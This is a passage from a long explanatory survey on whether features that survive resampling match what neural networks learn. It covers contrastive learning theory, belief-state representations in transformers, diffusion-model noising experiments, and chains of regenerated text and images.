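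Agreement is also harder when concepts don't have clearly separate scales. The shape of a tree depends partly on its branches, and we can't measure one without learning about the other. In a random walk, Alice and Bob might choose different positions along the path as their large-scale landmarks. In such cases, Eisenstat expects each of Alice's latents to correspond to a few of Bob's instead of just one.

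The theory scores a set of latents but gives no method for finding one, and 36 variables have about 69 billion subsets. Demski notes that condensation ignores how much computation is needed, so a one-way permutation causes the same problem as before. He also finds it hard to justify the assumption that the clerk must fetch every notebook with a relevant tag, except by the results it makes possible.

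Eisenstat thinks Wentworth's theory is too objective, because it suggests there is one correct way to represent the world. He would prefer a theory of what particular agents have in common. Demski therefore interprets the variables as questions that interest the agents. In *Condensation and Relevance* (2026), he explains that the agents need to agree only that these variables exist, as they might with the readings of scientific instruments. This makes the dependence on goals explicit, but the agreement theorem still assumes that Alice and Bob start with the same variables.

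The division into variables matters even for a biased coin. In a version of condensation that measures the length of written strings instead of entropy, recording one flip takes a whole bit no matter how biased the coin is, so knowing the bias doesn't shorten the record. If we treat several flips together as one variable, the bias becomes worth recording. Demski suggests fixing this by allowing symbols of different lengths, so that a likely result could take less than one bit, but he hasn't worked out the details.

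Condensation also doesn't remove the difference between (b, b) and (b, 0). The latent b belongs to both variables in the first description, but only to the first variable in the second. The bit no longer vanishes from the theory, but whether it counts as a shared concept or a private detail still depends on the description we choose.

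## Do training objectives favour the features that survive longest?

Anyone who trains a neural network must first divide the world into variables, at least by choosing the network's inputs and outputs. In one popular family of training methods, this division defines a resampling process, and the objective ranks features by how long they survive in it. Language models are trained differently, and their objective can reward a feature that lasts only a word or two.

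### Two crops of one photograph

*Contrastive learning* trains a network without labels. A program picks a photograph and makes two altered copies, called views, for example by cropping it in two random places. The network turns each view into a list of numbers. Training adjusts the network until two views of the same photograph get similar lists and views of different photographs get dissimilar ones.

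The photograph and the view are two variables, and we can resample each in turn given the other. We erase the photograph and draw another that could have produced the view, then erase the view and draw another from the new photograph. Starting from a crop of grey fur, we might move from one cat to another, and then to a crop of the second cat's ear. The first cat's pose is lost at once, but it may take many rounds to reach a photograph of a bridge.

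In *Provable Guarantees for Self-Supervised Deep Learning with Spectral Contrastive Loss*, HaoChen, Wei and colleagues (2021) represented views as points in a graph, with a line between any two that can come from the same photograph. Views of the same kind of object form connected groups, much like the groups of states that a resampler can't leave. HaoChen and colleagues also designed a training loss that picks out the graph's slowest-fading features.

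To see how it works, let K(a, b) be the similarity that the network gives to views a and b, found by multiplying their lists entry by entry and adding up. The loss is

average of K² over unrelated views − 2 × average of K over views of the same photograph.

Let r(a, b) be the probability that a and b occur as a real pair, divided by the probability that they would occur together by chance. Averaging K over real pairs is the same as averaging K × r over unrelated views. The loss therefore equals the average of (K − r)² over unrelated views, minus a constant, so training makes K as close to r as it can.

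The ratio r is a sum of terms λ × f(a) × f(b), one for each independent feature f of the resampling process. Each full round of resampling multiplies a feature's correlation with its starting value by that feature's λ. If the network's lists have d entries, K can match only d of these terms, and the squared error is smallest when those are the d terms with the largest λ. One of them is a constant, with λ = 1, and the others are the features that survive longest. The network may learn mixtures of these features, but a linear map can recover the originals.

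*Contrastive Learning Can Find An Optimal Basis For Approximately View-Invariant Functions* (Johnson, El Hanchi and Maddison, 2022) showed that two other widely used contrastive losses also have r as their target, in one case up to a constant factor. It also showed exactly how agreement between views relates to survival. If a feature is scaled to have a variance of 1, the average squared difference between its values on two views of the same photograph is 2 − 2λ. A feature with an average squared difference of 0.04 therefore has a λ of 0.98 and survives for about 50 rounds.

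The experiments testing this used two artificial tasks for which the right answer could be calculated. One used points in overlapping rectangles, and the other showed the network a random sample of pixels from handwritten digits. With enough tuning, networks with different losses and different kinds of output recovered approximately the same features. But when each view kept 50 pixels instead of 10, more of the λ values were close to 1 and the networks recovered fewer of the features correctly.

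Ordinary photographs may be even harder. Johnson and colleagues cite an argument by Nikunj Saunshi and others that the usual views of different photographs hardly overlap. Suppose a crop leads to a random photograph once in a million rounds and back to its own the rest of the time. Every fact about the photograph, from the presence of a dog to the number of leaves on a tree, then survives for about a million rounds. Survival time no longer ranks the features, so the network's architecture or the way it learns must explain why it favours dogs over leaf counts.

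### Any input and any context

The same mathematics covers much more than crops. In *Contextures*, Zhai, Yang and colleagues (2025) replace the view with any variable that accompanies the input, such as a label, a damaged copy of the input or a similar item from the same dataset. They call this variable the context. We can then apply singular value decomposition to the input and the context, as we did for the two-variable resampler. A network *learns the contexture* if its d outputs are equivalent, up to a linear map, to the d functions of the input with the largest singular values, excluding the constant function. Zhai and colleagues proved that the best solutions of HaoChen's loss learn the contexture, as do those of a loss that needs no unrelated pairs.

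Some other objectives distort the ranking of features by durability. If we train a network to reconstruct photographs from damaged copies and score it by squared error in each pixel, a feature that changes many pixels counts for more than an equally durable one that changes few. The brightness of the sky might count for more than the position of a ball. Similarly, an ordinary classifier gives more weight to features that identify classes with many examples, unless we adjust the loss.

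Zhai and colleagues also worked out when the longest-surviving features are the best ones to have. Suppose we want to predict some target from d features with a linear formula, and all we know about the target is that it keeps at least a fraction c of its correlation over one round of resampling. No choice of d features has a smaller worst-case error than the d slowest, provided that c is close enough to the largest λ. The worst target mixes the slowest feature of all with the slowest one we left out, and the share of its variance that we miss is

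(λ₁ − c) / (λ₁ − λ_{d+1}).

For the two normally distributed measurements with a correlation of 0.99, λ₁ is 0.9801. If c is 0.972, a single feature can leave up to 42% of the target's variance unexplained, while ten features leave at most 4.5%. The theorem does not guarantee similarly small errors for targets that fade quickly.

In one experiment, Zhai and colleagues used a table of measurements of abalone, a kind of sea snail, and took the context of each item to be one of its 30 nearest neighbours. They calculated the 128 slowest features exactly and compared them with the 128 outputs of a trained network. The agreement reached about 0.9 for networks of a suitable size, where 1 means that the two sets match up to a linear map. Larger networks sometimes did worse after the same number of training passes, probably because they were harder to train. This is good evidence that a network can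 find these features in a small table, but it doesn't show how closely a large image model approximates them.

Long survival isn't always a good sign, either. If the context is an exact copy of the input, every feature survives forever, so survival gives the network no basis for choosing among them. If the context is independent of the input, nothing survives. On two other small datasets, about credit applications and breast tumours, prediction errors were lowest when input and context were moderately associated.

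### Recovering the variables behind a scene

Contrastive losses identify a set of features but don't guarantee that the features correspond to anything in the world. Such a guarantee requires assumptions about how the world produces the data. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, May 2026) proves one for LeJEPA, a training method that pulls the outputs for two views together and makes the outputs as a whole follow a bell curve in every direction. The second requirement stops the network from giving every input the same output.

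They assume that a scene has n independent hidden variables, such as the brightness of a lamp and the position of a ball, and that an unknown process turns these variables into pictures. From the first picture of a pair to the second, each variable changes at random but keeps a correlation of ρ with its old value. If the variables follow bell curves, the best possible network recovers them exactly, apart from a rotation.

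As with the two bell-curve measurements, a hidden variable has a correlation of ρ between one picture and the next, while its finer details have correlations of only ρ², ρ³ and so on. An output that curves as a hidden variable rises includes some of these finer details, which lower the agreement between pictures. The best outputs are therefore straight-line functions of the hidden variables.

The rotation matters if we are looking for concepts. The network's outputs together contain the brightness and the position, but each output may mix the two, because both survive equally well and the objective doesn't separate them.

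Unequal survival separates variables, but ranking features by survival can favour minute details of a slow variable over the whole of a faster one. Suppose brightness has a correlation of 0.99 between pictures and the ball's position has a correlation of 0.9. Suppose the objective also requires only that the outputs be uncorrelated and have equal variances, as some related methods do. Brightness itself, its squared distance from the mean and the next eight finer details of brightness all have correlations above 0.9. A network with ten outputs would therefore use all of them for brightness and none for the ball's position.

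This kind of crowding out may have happened when Klindt and colleagues trained LeJEPA on videos of a simulated robot arm with two joints, one slower than the other. When the paired frames were two steps apart, a linear function of the model's outputs explained 73% of the variance in the slower joint's angle and about 1% in the faster joint's. When the frames were 16 steps apart, it explained 63% for the slower joint and 87% for the faster one. But the arm's movements broke several of the theorem's assumptions, so crowding out may not be the whole explanation.

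In artificial data that met the assumptions, recovery was almost perfect, with more than 99.9% of the variance explained for up to 1,024 hidden variables. Klindt and colleagues also proved that, within a broad class of worlds, the bell curve is the only distribution for which the outputs must be straight-line functions of the hidden variables. But with other distributions in this class, the slowest function of each variable still either always rises or always falls as the variable increases, so it can be used to answer the same yes-or-no questions.

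### The designer chooses what survives

Another group of theorems replaces the bell curve with the assumption that part of the scene stays exactly the same between views. Julius von Kügelgen and colleagues called this part the content and the rest the style. In 2021 they proved that if every aspect of the style changes at least some of the time, and the process that produces the images is smooth and reversible, the outputs learned with a contrastive objective contain all of the content and none of the style. This holds even if the two are statistically dependent.

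The content is the common part of the two views, since an observer could compute it exactly from either one. It can be continuous because the views share it without noise. They therefore have no joint probability density, and the theorem that limits exact survival to countably many alternatives doesn't apply. The exact guarantee fails if there is any noise in the content.

In 2024, Dingling Yao and colleagues extended the result to more than two views, such as a camera, a microphone and a touch sensor, that each detect only some of the hidden variables. For any group of views, training can isolate the block of variables that all of them detect. These blocks resemble the latents in Eisenstat's theory of condensation, which assigns a latent to every subset of the observed variables. But the theorems don't guarantee that training separates the variables within a block, so if shape and size are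 in the same block, the network may mix them.

Whether a property counts as content or style depends on how the views are made. If the program recolours each view at random, colour is style, and the network learns to ignore it. A network trained this way should be good at telling chairs from dogs but bad at telling ripe tomatoes from unripe ones. If the program never changes colours, colour is content. If every photograph has a serial number printed across it that cropping never removes, the number is also content, and the objective rewards the network for encoding it.

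Wentworth's resampling uses the probabilities of the world itself, whereas a contrastive learner uses a joint distribution that its designer partly invented. Zhai and colleagues apply this point to the idea that large models converge on an underlying reality. In their theory, large models trained on the same context learn similar features because they approximate the same mathematical target, but people designed the context. So if two networks trained on the same kinds of image crops agree, we learn little about which concepts are natural.

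The designer has fewer choices to make with video, because the world determines what changes from one frame to the next. But the designer still has to choose the interval between frames, and that choice helped determine which joint of the robot arm the network could track.

### Topics in language models

A language model learns to predict the next token, usually a word or part of a word, from the earlier ones. This objective doesn't specify which parts of the text should match. If the text were exchangeable, meaning that reordering its tokens didn't change their joint probability, de Finetti's theorem would guarantee that a perfect predictor behaves as if it were inferring a hidden parameter. Real text isn't exchangeable, but its topic depends much less on word order than its grammar does.

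Zhang, McCoy and colleagues (2023), in *Deep de Finetti*, looked for topics inside language models. They began with artificial documents that had no word order, each with 100 words from a vocabulary of 1,000 and its own mixture of five topics. They trained a small language model on these documents, then trained a *linear probe*, a simple formula that estimates the mixture from the model's internal activity. In the easiest version, the probe identified the main topic 83% of the time, compared with 87% for the statistical method that exactly matched how they had made the documents.

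However, a probe that used only a learned list of numbers for each word, without any language model, scored 86%. The words alone reveal much of the topic, so a probe can find it without the model having inferred anything. As a check, Zhang and colleagues tried their models on documents with unrelated sets of topics. The probe worked well only when the documents had the same topics as the model's training data, which suggests that training had taught the model something about those topics.

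The pattern was similar in real text, where another program's estimates of the topics had to serve as the right answers. For Wikipedia articles with 20 topics, probes identified the main one 88.5% of the time in the best model, a version of GPT-2, and 58% in an untrained GPT-2 with random weights. For posts to online newsgroups, the figures were 63% for the best model and 27% for the untrained one. Training clearly makes topics easier to read, but the untrained scores show how much of the probes' success doesn't depend on it.

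### Does a model believe in the coin's bias?

A probe can find a topic in a model whose predictions break the rules that de Finetti's theorem implies. One of these rules, the *martingale property*, is that imagining more data should not change a prediction on average. Suppose Bob has seen 7 heads in 10 flips, so his tally gives a 2/3 chance of heads next. If he imagines another head, his prediction rises to 9/13, and if he imagines a tail, it falls to 8/13. Since he expects a head with probability 2/3, his average prediction after imagining a flip is still 2/3.

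In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested whether language models treat a coin as having a fixed unknown bias. They showed each model 50 flips of a coin that landed heads 30%, 50% or 70% of the time, then had it continue the list many times over. If a model treated the bias as fixed, the average of its generated flips would stay level, and so would the correlation between them. Most models passed over 25 further flips, though GPT-4 often failed. Over 100 flips, more of them drifted.

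A long list also gives a model more chances to lose track of its task. If it has a 1% chance of doing so at each flip, it will lose track at least once in 22% of the short lists and 63% of the long ones. Falck and colleagues discarded outliers for this reason. But models also failed on shorter lists of other data. Most of the models clearly failed with numbers from a bell curve, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed with short descriptions of patients' symptoms and diagnoses. All of these models are now several generations old.

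Later work has mostly looked for a replacement for the exact rule. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) accepts that current models cannot agree exactly with de Finetti's theorem, since reordering examples can change what they predict next. *Architectural and Inferential Inductive Biases For Exchangeable Sequence Modeling* (2025) points out that making a model ignore the order doesn't solve the problem. For example, a model could predict heads with a probability equal to the square of the proportion of heads so far. This model ignores the order, but after 7 heads in 10 flips it predicts heads with a probability of 49%, and its predictions drift further down as it generates more flips.

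*From Drift to Coherence* (2026) drops the assumption of exchangeability and applies the martingale property to a model's own sequence of generated answers. If the property holds, Doob's theorem guarantees that the model's predictions converge to a limit, and the spread of possible limits measures the model's uncertainty. This limit corresponds to the coin's bias. If the predictions drift, the theorem no longer guarantees that the model's continuations preserve any such fixed quantity, even when a probe can read a sensible estimate of the bias at every step.

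### Beliefs about a changing state

Most of what helps to predict the next word changes as the text goes on. A *hidden Markov model* is a simple way to generate data like this. Its hidden state changes at random from step to step, and each step produces a token with probabilities that depend on the state. The best predictor keeps a *belief state*, the probability of each hidden state given the tokens so far. After each token, it multiplies every old probability by the chance of moving to each new state while producing that token, adds up the results for each new state, and rescales them to sum to 1.

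With three hidden states, we can plot a belief state as a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. For a process called Mess3, the possible beliefs form a fractal. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained a small transformer, the usual type of network for language models, to predict tokens from Mess3. They then fitted a linear map from its 64 internal numbers to the beliefs, and the map's outputs formed the fractal. The fractal emerged gradually during training and vanished when they matched the internal numbers with the wrong beliefs. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) reports that recurrent networks contain the same kind of structure.

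The information in this fractal doesn't last. Mess3 has a single connected group of states and no fixed cycle, so a belief about the current hidden state tells us less and less about later ones. The network represents this information, even though it will soon be useless, because it helps with the current prediction.

Shai and colleagues found an even clearer case in a process that repeatedly produces two random bits, then a third that makes the sum of all three even. A network has to remember the first two bits to predict the third, but it can forget all three as soon as it has seen them. These are the same bits that survived when we redrew one at a time, but redrawing the whole group would erase them immediately. The position within each group lasts forever because it is a clock that advances by one step with each bit.

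Beliefs in this process can differ even when they imply the same probabilities for the next bit, so the experiment could distinguish information needed to predict the next bit from information needed only for later bits. Distances between the network's internal representations matched distances between belief states with an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. The R² for next-bit probabilities was only 0.31. The network had kept information about later bits, although training scored it only on the next one.

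Large language models do something similar with processes they have never seen. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, gave six open models sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov models, most of them newly invented. Without further training, the models' predictions became fairly accurate, and linear probes recovered the belief states with an R² of 0.83 to 0.99 at the best layer. In their main Mess3 example, the hidden state has a 4% chance of changing at each step, which gives it a survival time of about 16 letters.

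Such high scores can mislead, because probes also did surprisingly well on some sequences in which each letter was random or depended only on the one before. Interventions give better evidence. When Balcells and colleagues replaced the internal activity that encoded the belief with activity that encoded a different one, the models' predictions moved towards those the new belief implied. Random beliefs did not produce the same shift. It is unclear whether information in the belief that doesn't affect the next letter influences later predictions.

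### Separate parts

Representing a joint belief about several hidden processes can take many dimensions, so it also matters how a network organises that belief. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, ran five small hidden processes and combined their outputs into a single token from a vocabulary of 432. Tracking every combination of hidden states takes 242 dimensions, while tracking each process separately takes only 10 and loses no information if the processes are independent given the tokens. Nothing in the data marked the tokens as combinations, but the trained network ended up using about 10 dimensions, with each process in its own part of the space.

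When the processes weren't quite independent, the network still separated them at first, which made its predictions less accurate, and added the missing dimensions later. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) found that transformers also represent beliefs about two agents separately when the agents respond to each other. This is closer to forming distinct concepts than anything the contrastive theorems guarantee, since LeJEPA may mix equally durable variables through rotation. But conditional independence separates the parts here, and it does so equally well whether they last three steps or forever.

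### What prediction pays for

The two kinds of training conflict directly in a simple example. Suppose each document is a long string of Hs and Ts, arranged in pairs whose second letter repeats the first. In half of the documents the pairs are HH 51% of the time, and in the other half they are TT 51% of the time.

A contrastive learner that compares two passages cut at random from the same document can use only the document's type, because that is all the passages share. A passage of 20,000 letters is enough to identify the type about 98% of the time. The letter at any particular position carries almost no information about a distant passage, so the objective does not reward the network for representing it.

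For next-token prediction the values are reversed. Remembering the first letter of a pair saves one bit when the network predicts the second letter, while knowing the document's type saves about 0.0003 bits when it predicts the first. The letter is worth about 3,500 times as much per pair, even though it matters for only one step and the type lasts for the whole document. A perfect predictor would represent both, since each improves its predictions, but a network with limited capacity or training would do better to learn the copying rule first.

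Training also rewards models such as BERT, which learn to fill in missing words from the words on both sides, for using whatever information is useful, however briefly it survives. Erasing a word and predicting it from all the others is exactly one step of the resampling in Wentworth's proposal, but training scores the model only on that step, and the nearest words usually help most. As Zhang and colleagues note, the model's rules for filling different gaps may also contradict each other, in which case they don't come from any single joint distribution.

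Training a model to predict favours features in proportion to how much they improve its predictions, whether or not they last. If we find a document's topic represented inside a language model, its usefulness for prediction is enough to explain why it is there. To detect a separate effect of survival, we would have to compare features that improve predictions equally but last for different lengths of time.

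## Do high-level features survive when data are noised and regenerated?

Generative models allow a more direct test of survival because they can regenerate missing parts of real pictures and texts. Researchers damage the data, have a model repair it, and compare the result with the original. We might expect abstract features to last longest. Almost any part of a photograph of a leopard is evidence that it shows a leopard, so the repaired photograph should still show one even if the whiskers change. Mathematicians have solved a simple model that shows when this reasoning works.

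### Copying a bit down a tree

Suppose someone writes down the result of a fair coin flip and b people copy it. Another b people copy each of those copies, and so on, and every copyist makes a mistake with probability e. Any single line of copies behaves like the faulty note. If e is 10%, the correlation between a copy and the original falls to about 0.01 after 20 generations. But if b is 2, the twentieth generation contains over a million copies, which together may reveal the original result even though no single copy does.

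To see when they do, score heads as 1 and tails as −1. If the original was heads, a copy in generation n has an average score of (1 − 2e)ⁿ, so the total over all bⁿ copies averages bⁿ(1 − 2e)ⁿ. If the copies' errors were independent, chance would move this total by about the square root of bⁿ. The signal divided by the noise is then

[b(1 − 2e)²]^(n/2),

which grows with n if b(1 − 2e)² is greater than 1 and shrinks if it is less.

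The threshold is still correct even though the errors aren't independent, since one early mistake affects a whole branch. A 1966 theorem by Harry Kesten and Bernt Stigum implies that above the threshold, the number of heads reveals something about the original however many generations have passed. Evans, Kenyon and colleagues proved in *Broadcasting on Trees and the Ising Model* (2000) that below the threshold, even the best possible method of reading the copies eventually does no better than guessing, and they extended the result to irregular trees.

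The limit is an error rate of about 14.6% when each copy is copied twice, and about 34% when it is copied ten times. With two copies of each copy and an error rate of 10%, Evans and colleagues' bounds imply that someone who sees a whole generation can name the original result at least 72% of the time, however late the generation is. At an error rate of 20%, the million copies in the twentieth generation together contain at most 0.0014 bits about the original result.

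The tail of the infinite tree contains information about the original flip above the threshold and is trivial below it. Because every combination of copies is possible, resampling conserves exactly the information in the tail. Above the threshold, if we redraw the copies one at a time, the original note soon changes, but the distant copies permanently preserve evidence of its first value.

Information can be influential without being recoverable. For b = 2 and error rates between 14.6% and 25%, setting every distant copy to heads would still make the original more likely to be heads, but the copies people actually produce are too mixed to reveal the original.

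The threshold is less simple when the message has more than two possible values. Mossel and Peres showed in *Information flow on trees* that below the corresponding threshold, counting how often each value appears eventually reveals nothing about the message, although the full arrangement of values sometimes still carries information about it. According to *Reconstruction of symmetric Potts Models* (2008), this happens with five or more values if all mistakes are equally likely.

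### Adding noise to photographs

A *diffusion model* generates pictures by removing noise. It is trained to recover pictures that have had varying amounts of random noise added to them. In *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data*, Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart (2024) added noise to a photograph in up to 1,000 steps, with the full 1,000 erasing it completely, and then had a diffusion model remove the noise. If the model has learned the exact probabilities, this is one round of resampling with two variables, the photograph and its noisy copy.

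To measure what survived, the researchers ran the original and regenerated images through ConvNeXt, a network that classifies photographs, and compared its internal activity layer by layer. The early layers respond to local details, and the last layers respond to the class, such as "leopard". The experiment used 10,000 photographs, ten from each of 1,000 classes.

With a little noise, the details changed but the class stayed the same. At about half the maximum number of steps, the last layers' representations of the original and new pictures suddenly became much less similar, and the new picture's class was close to a random choice. In the early layers, the similarity changed smoothly throughout, and beyond the threshold it was higher than in the late layers. One leopard became a butterfly with the leopard's colours and black spots, and a car became a sofa whose armrests had the shape of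 the headlights.

Abstract features therefore last longest under mild noise, as expected, but not under heavy noise. Classifiers learn to ignore small details, which might by itself explain why the last layers change least under mild noise, but can't explain why they change most under heavy noise. Sclocchi and colleagues found the same reversal in several networks with a different design.

The researchers who introduced this kind of test concluded from individual pictures that heavy noise preserves only large-scale features. Part of the disagreement is about what "large-scale" means. Noise hides fine texture before it hides broad patches of light and dark, so a blurred outline can outlast the texture. But different animals can have similar outlines, so preserving the outline does not guarantee that the class is preserved.

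### Why the class disappears suddenly

Sclocchi and colleagues explain the threshold with an artificial grammar, the *Random Hierarchy Model*. The grammar rewrites a symbol for the class as a pair of symbols, then each of those as another pair, and so on for ten levels. Only the bottom row is visible. In their main example there are 32 symbols, and each can be rewritten as any of 8 pairs. No pair can come from two different symbols, so 256 of the 1,024 possible pairs are legal at each level.

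If noise makes one symbol in a pair hard to read, a wrong guess gives a legal pair only about a quarter of the time. Otherwise, the reader can detect the mistake and correct it from the context. Since either symbol could be wrong, each level up multiplies the rate of rare errors by about 2 × 1/4, or 1/2. Errors therefore become rarer at each higher level, and the reader recovers the class almost perfectly. In general, the factor is sf, where s is the number of symbols in each spelling and f is the fraction of possible spellings that are legal.

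Once the noise is too heavy, there is not enough context to correct the errors, and they multiply. In a very deep tree, the probability of recovering the class then drops abruptly to that of guessing. A symbol near the bottom has no such threshold, because it can survive on its own wherever the noise leaves it legible. If more than half of the pairs are legal, sf is greater than 1, and even slight noise destroys the class in a deep enough tree.

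More branches make the copied bit easier to recover, but they make the grammar's class harder to recover if f stays the same. On the copying tree, each branch carries a separate copy of the message. In the grammar, the symbols in a spelling jointly determine their parent, so each extra symbol is another place for an error. The class of a photograph is partly similar, because many parts provide evidence for it but a model needs enough of them at once.

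### Words that change together

In a follow-up paper, *Probing the Latent Hierarchical Structure of Data via Diffusion Models* (2024), Sclocchi, Favero and colleagues looked for signs of this structure in text. They took 300 passages of 128 tokens from Wikipedia, hid some tokens and had a model fill them in, repeating this 50 times for each fraction hidden. When they hid few tokens, isolated words changed. When they hid about 60%, changes clustered in blocks of up to seven or eight tokens, and the blocks became smaller when they hid more.

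The grammar has a peak of this kind at the point where the class is lost, because changing a symbol high in the tree changes everything below it. Sclocchi and colleagues also found one in photographs. They divided each picture into 49 patches, and changes in different patches were most strongly linked at 60% to 70% of the maximum number of steps, around the point where the class changed.

Nearby words and image patches are correlated anyway, so the researchers also analysed random patterns with long-range correlations but no hierarchy. In these patterns, the linked regions kept growing until the noise had erased everything, instead of peaking earlier. This is good evidence that text and photographs have layers of structure. It is weaker evidence about how long a topic survives, because the text experiment measured which words changed together rather than what the passages were about.

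### One token at a time

Measuring how long a feature lasts takes more than one round of noising and regeneration. In *Sampling Data with Chains of Forward-Backward Diffusion Steps*, Kang, Levi and colleagues (2026) repeated the procedure, starting each round from the sample regenerated in the previous one. When each round hides a single token and refills it given the others, the procedure is exactly the resampling Wentworth proposed.

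In the artificial grammar, too, the identity of a connected group survives forever. Here, the group consists of legal sentences linked by one-token changes. Kang and colleagues estimated when these groups break up by counting how many new changes become legal, on average, after one change. If that number is below one, the process soon runs out of new changes and stays in a small group. For a very deep grammar with pairs, their formula puts the threshold at f ≈ 0.40. In simulations below this threshold, some information about the starting sentence survived at every level, from the visible tokens to the class. Permanent survival therefore doesn't separate abstract features from details here, because strict rules also preserve the details.

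Higher and lower levels do change at different speeds. A symbol can change when any of its s children changes, but each child's change reaches it only about a fraction f of the time. If sf is less than 1, higher levels change more slowly, and if it is greater than 1, they change faster. Hiding more tokens per round can also reverse the order, even in a strict grammar. So the number of variables redrawn at once, which the idea of resampling doesn't specify, can determine whether the most durable features are abstract.

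Kang and colleagues found the same reversal in real data. They ran 64 chains from each of 256 passages of 128 tokens, then compared the passages by the activity they produced inside Mistral 7B, a language model. When each round hid and refilled one token, activity stayed similar to its starting state longest in the deeper of the early and middle layers, which probably represent more abstract features. The order reversed when about 80% of the tokens were refilled at once. Chains started from 20 photographs behaved similarly over 100 rounds. At 10% of the maximum noise, activity in the class-related layers stayed similar longest, but at 80% it drifted from its starting state slightly faster than activity in the early layers.

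This supports the idea that abstract features outlast details under gentle resampling, but the text chains were short. After the model had redrawn about 300 tokens, its accumulated errors began to turn the text into nonsense. By then it had redrawn each position only two or three times on average, and if it chose positions at random, it had left about a tenth of the original tokens untouched. The experiment therefore shows which features fade first, but it was too short to show which would last for thousands of rounds.

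Kang and colleagues conclude that in natural language, one-token changes can't connect all the sentences. The slow fading is consistent with that, but a passage could also change very slowly without being permanently trapped. A language model normally gives every token a nonzero probability. All passages of a given length are then connected, and no information about the original passage survives forever.

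### Learning from the previous learner

Some chains replace the whole text or picture at every step, with each output becoming the next input. In one version, which researchers who study the evolution of language call *iterated learning*, each person learns a language from sentences the previous person produced, then produces sentences for the next.

In *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, Griffiths and Kalish (2007) assumed that all learners begin with the same *prior*, a probability for each possible language before they hear anything. Each learner hears the previous learner's sentences, updates these probabilities using Bayes' theorem, picks a language at random according to the result, and produces sentences for the next learner. The process therefore alternates between resampling the language given the sentences and resampling the sentences given the language.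 If every language can eventually lead to every other, and the chain doesn't cycle, the probability that a learner speaks a given language converges to its prior probability, whatever language the first speaker used.

Suppose two languages use different words for half of all objects. Speakers use the wrong word 5% of the time, each learner hears one word for one object, and the learners' prior gives the first language a probability of 60%. Each generation then keeps about 40% of the previous generation's correlation with the original speaker's language, which leaves about 1% after five generations. From then on, about 60% of learners speak the first language whichever language the chain began with, so the chain's typical output reflects the learners' prior and carries no information about the original speaker.

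As with the faulty note, information about the original lasts forever only if learners never confuse the two languages. Griffiths and Kalish also considered learners who always choose the most probable language. If the prior for the first language were 97% in our example, such a learner would never choose the second after hearing one word. Everyone after the original speaker would speak the first language, so a strong preference would become a universal rule in one generation.

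### Lighthouses and palaces

Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025), in *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, built a similar chain in which Stable Diffusion XL turned a prompt into a picture and LLaVA's description of the picture became the next prompt. The researchers ran 700 chains for 100 rounds each, with seven levels of randomness. The starting prompts varied, and one described someone sitting alone in nature who finds an eight-page book in a forgotten language. The chains ended in just 12 dominant motifs, including stormy lighthouses and palatial interiors.

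This is mostly evidence of habitual output. Arend Hintze blames the training data, which reflects the scenes people like to photograph. The choice among 12 motifs could still contain up to about 3.6 bits of information about the prompt, so convergence alone doesn't prove that all of it disappeared. We could test this by running each prompt many times and checking whether runs of the same prompt end in the same motif more often than runs of different prompts. PetaPixel's *AI Image Generators Resort Back to the Same 12 Photo Styles* (2025) reproduces a caption from the study stating that chains reached similar endpoints however diverse the prompts were, which suggests that little of this information survived.

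Motifs can last a long time. Scimex's *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them* reports that in runs of up to 1,000 rounds, the pictures settled after about 100 rounds but sometimes switched suddenly to another motif several hundred rounds later. So a lighthouse at round 100 may carry a good deal of information about the picture at round 300, although the experiment did not find that information in the prompts lasted. Wentworth's procedure starts from a typical state of the system, such as the lighthouse, whereas these chains started from prompts that the two models would rarely produce themselves.

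### A telephone game for language models

Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, directly measured how much chains of generated text depend on their starting text. They gave 20 human-written texts to six language models released in 2023 and 2024. Each chain repeated one task: rephrase the previous text without changing its meaning, take inspiration from it, or continue it. They ran five chains of 50 steps for every combination of text, model and task.

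For each property, such as length, Perez and colleagues fitted a straight line that predicts its final value from its initial value. A slope of 0 means the initial value doesn't help predict the final one, while a slope of 1 means an initial difference between two texts is, on average, just as large at the end. They define the strength of an *attractor*, the value towards which a chain drifts, as 1 minus the slope.

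Rephrasing preserved the most and continuing the least, as expected from the instructions. The rephrased texts kept much of their original spread between positive and negative tone. Toxicity, a score for rude or disrespectful language, had the strongest attractor and quickly fell close to zero in nearly every chain. The low final toxicity comes from the models' tendencies, but the slopes for other properties are evidence that some information about the original texts survived 50 rewrites.

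However, a slope can be close to zero even when information survives. If every chain cut toxicity to a hundredth of its initial value, the slope would be only 0.01, but the final scores would still rank the texts perfectly. A correlation would distinguish this case from one in which the ranking was lost. The shape of the final distribution doesn't show how much information survives either. With the two Llama models, the final positivity scores formed two separate peaks. These would preserve up to one bit about the initial text if all of a text's chains reliably ended in the same peak, but none if the chains split between the peaks at random.

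In all of these experiments, each output had only one successor, but Perez and colleagues note that real texts circulate through networks with many senders and receivers. On the copying tree, having many successors preserves a bit that is lost along any single line of copies. Similarly, a property that fades from each telephone chain could still be recoverable from all the surviving versions together.

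## Which features do different models share, and does survival predict them?

The experiments with chains of regenerated text and pictures measured what lasts when one or two models do the resampling. Wentworth hypothesizes that many different minds will learn approximately the same concepts. If they do so because those concepts survive resampling, the features that separately trained models share should be the ones that persist through many rounds. To test this, we need to know how much models share, which depends heavily on how we measure it.

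### Neighbouring pictures and neighbouring captions

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) argues that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, which it compares to Plato's idea of an ideal reality. It reports that as vision models and language models get larger, they measure the distances between items more similarly.

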